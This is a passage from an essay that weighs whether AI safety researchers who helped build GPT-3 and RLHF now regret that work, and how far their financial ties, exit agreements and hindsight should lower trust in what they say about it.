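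Amodei's position shifted during 2026. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies would build it almost as fast and authoritarian countries would continue regardless. He allowed for a modest slowdown if democracies used export controls on chips to gain time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* goes further and asks developers to improve their models more slowly. The January essay repeated his argument for GPT-3, that somebody less careful would build it first. If developers can agree on a slower pace, that argument was too pessimistic about coordination, at least among the few companies now at the frontier.

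Defenders can answer that only a frontier company could make the offer, because a safety group with no large models has nothing to slow down. Christiano gave this some support when he told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. That is real influence, but the defenders' argument works only if Anthropic uses it. A critic such as Ellen would add that the same people helped create the race they now want to slow.

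### Colleagues who have said less

Irving has spoken about his plans for debate and the benefits of a pause, but he doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it was a mistake to take the case for scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind.

Leike has criticised OpenAI more than the techniques. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products there, and he soon joined Anthropic. He comes closest to judging RLHF in a 2026 Anthropic study he co-wrote on its limits for agents, which leaves open whether developing the method early was wise.

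Schulman also moved to Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and left within about six months. He has explained in detail how his team made ChatGPT, but he does not seem to have publicly weighed the good it did against the harm.

Kaplan and Clark apparently haven't given an overall verdict either. Both helped write the 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, which describes the effect of scaling laws on investment as a fact about the field and neither expresses nor denies regret.

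We can infer little from this silence, because people rarely publish assessments of their own careers, and several of these researchers now have jobs where admitting fault would have consequences. But it means that the defence of this work relies heavily on Christiano, who was less involved in GPT-3 than Amodei, Kaplan or Brown.

### How far to trust the testimony

Money is the most obvious reason for caution. Anthropic's founders own large stakes in a company that would not exist if they had concluded that safety people should stay away from the frontier. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Wells links to a *Guardian* report that its offering document warned of existential risks to humanity. The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Amodei wrote in his January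 essay that all the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That reduces their financial motive, though people can also care about a company's success for its own sake.

Christiano told readers of his announcement that he owns no OpenAI shares now and owned none when he joined the US government's standards institute in 2024. His answer leaves open whether he owned any in January 2023, when he published his defence of RLHF.

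He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes its ban on disparaging remarks made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". He had never mentioned the agreement in public until somebody asked him in 2026. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who investigated these contracts, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone from them. The exceptions were agreements that bound both sides, which she thought probably included those of Anthropic's leaders. If so, some of the people who built GPT-3 may still not be free to criticise OpenAI.

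The agreement doesn't seem to have stopped Christiano from criticizing OpenAI. In 2022 he wrote that OpenAI had not adequately considered the harm of speeding up AI, and in 2023 that it was reasonable to call the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision". Both remarks were about OpenAI's choices, though, and he may judge his own project more generously.

Christiano's new role has probably made his statements more cautious. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen. He said he had softened the tone of his announcement because he was becoming a director, yet one reader found it stark compared with his earlier writing. His warnings are therefore more credible than those of someone with a reason to exaggerate. Another reader, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, was harsher, arguing that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano,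 to behave with low integrity. He thought the field most needs to learn how AI companies came to capture so much of it.

Hindsight affects the critics' accounts too. Habryka recalled that when he raised warnings before ChatGPT, Christiano and others thought a large commercial effect was unlikely because, if RLHF were so valuable, researchers interested in capabilities would already be working on it. He added that the same people had defended their work by saying that it might well not happen without them. He admitted that he might be misremembering and suggested checking old comments.

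Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF sooner or later, that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem, and that his group had worked on it before it mattered much commercially. This answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, since work that is bound to happen can still be worth doing a few years early, but it doesn't really answer the point about the forecast. Christiano still thought that RLHF had made only a modest difference to ChatGPT, so he had no reason to regard his prediction as a failure.

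The reasoning that Habryka attributed to him looks weak now. It took capabilities researchers' lack of interest in RLHF as a sign that the method would not matter commercially, which assumed that companies would recognize good ideas sooner than they did. InstructGPT's success with customers showed that those researchers had left something valuable undone.
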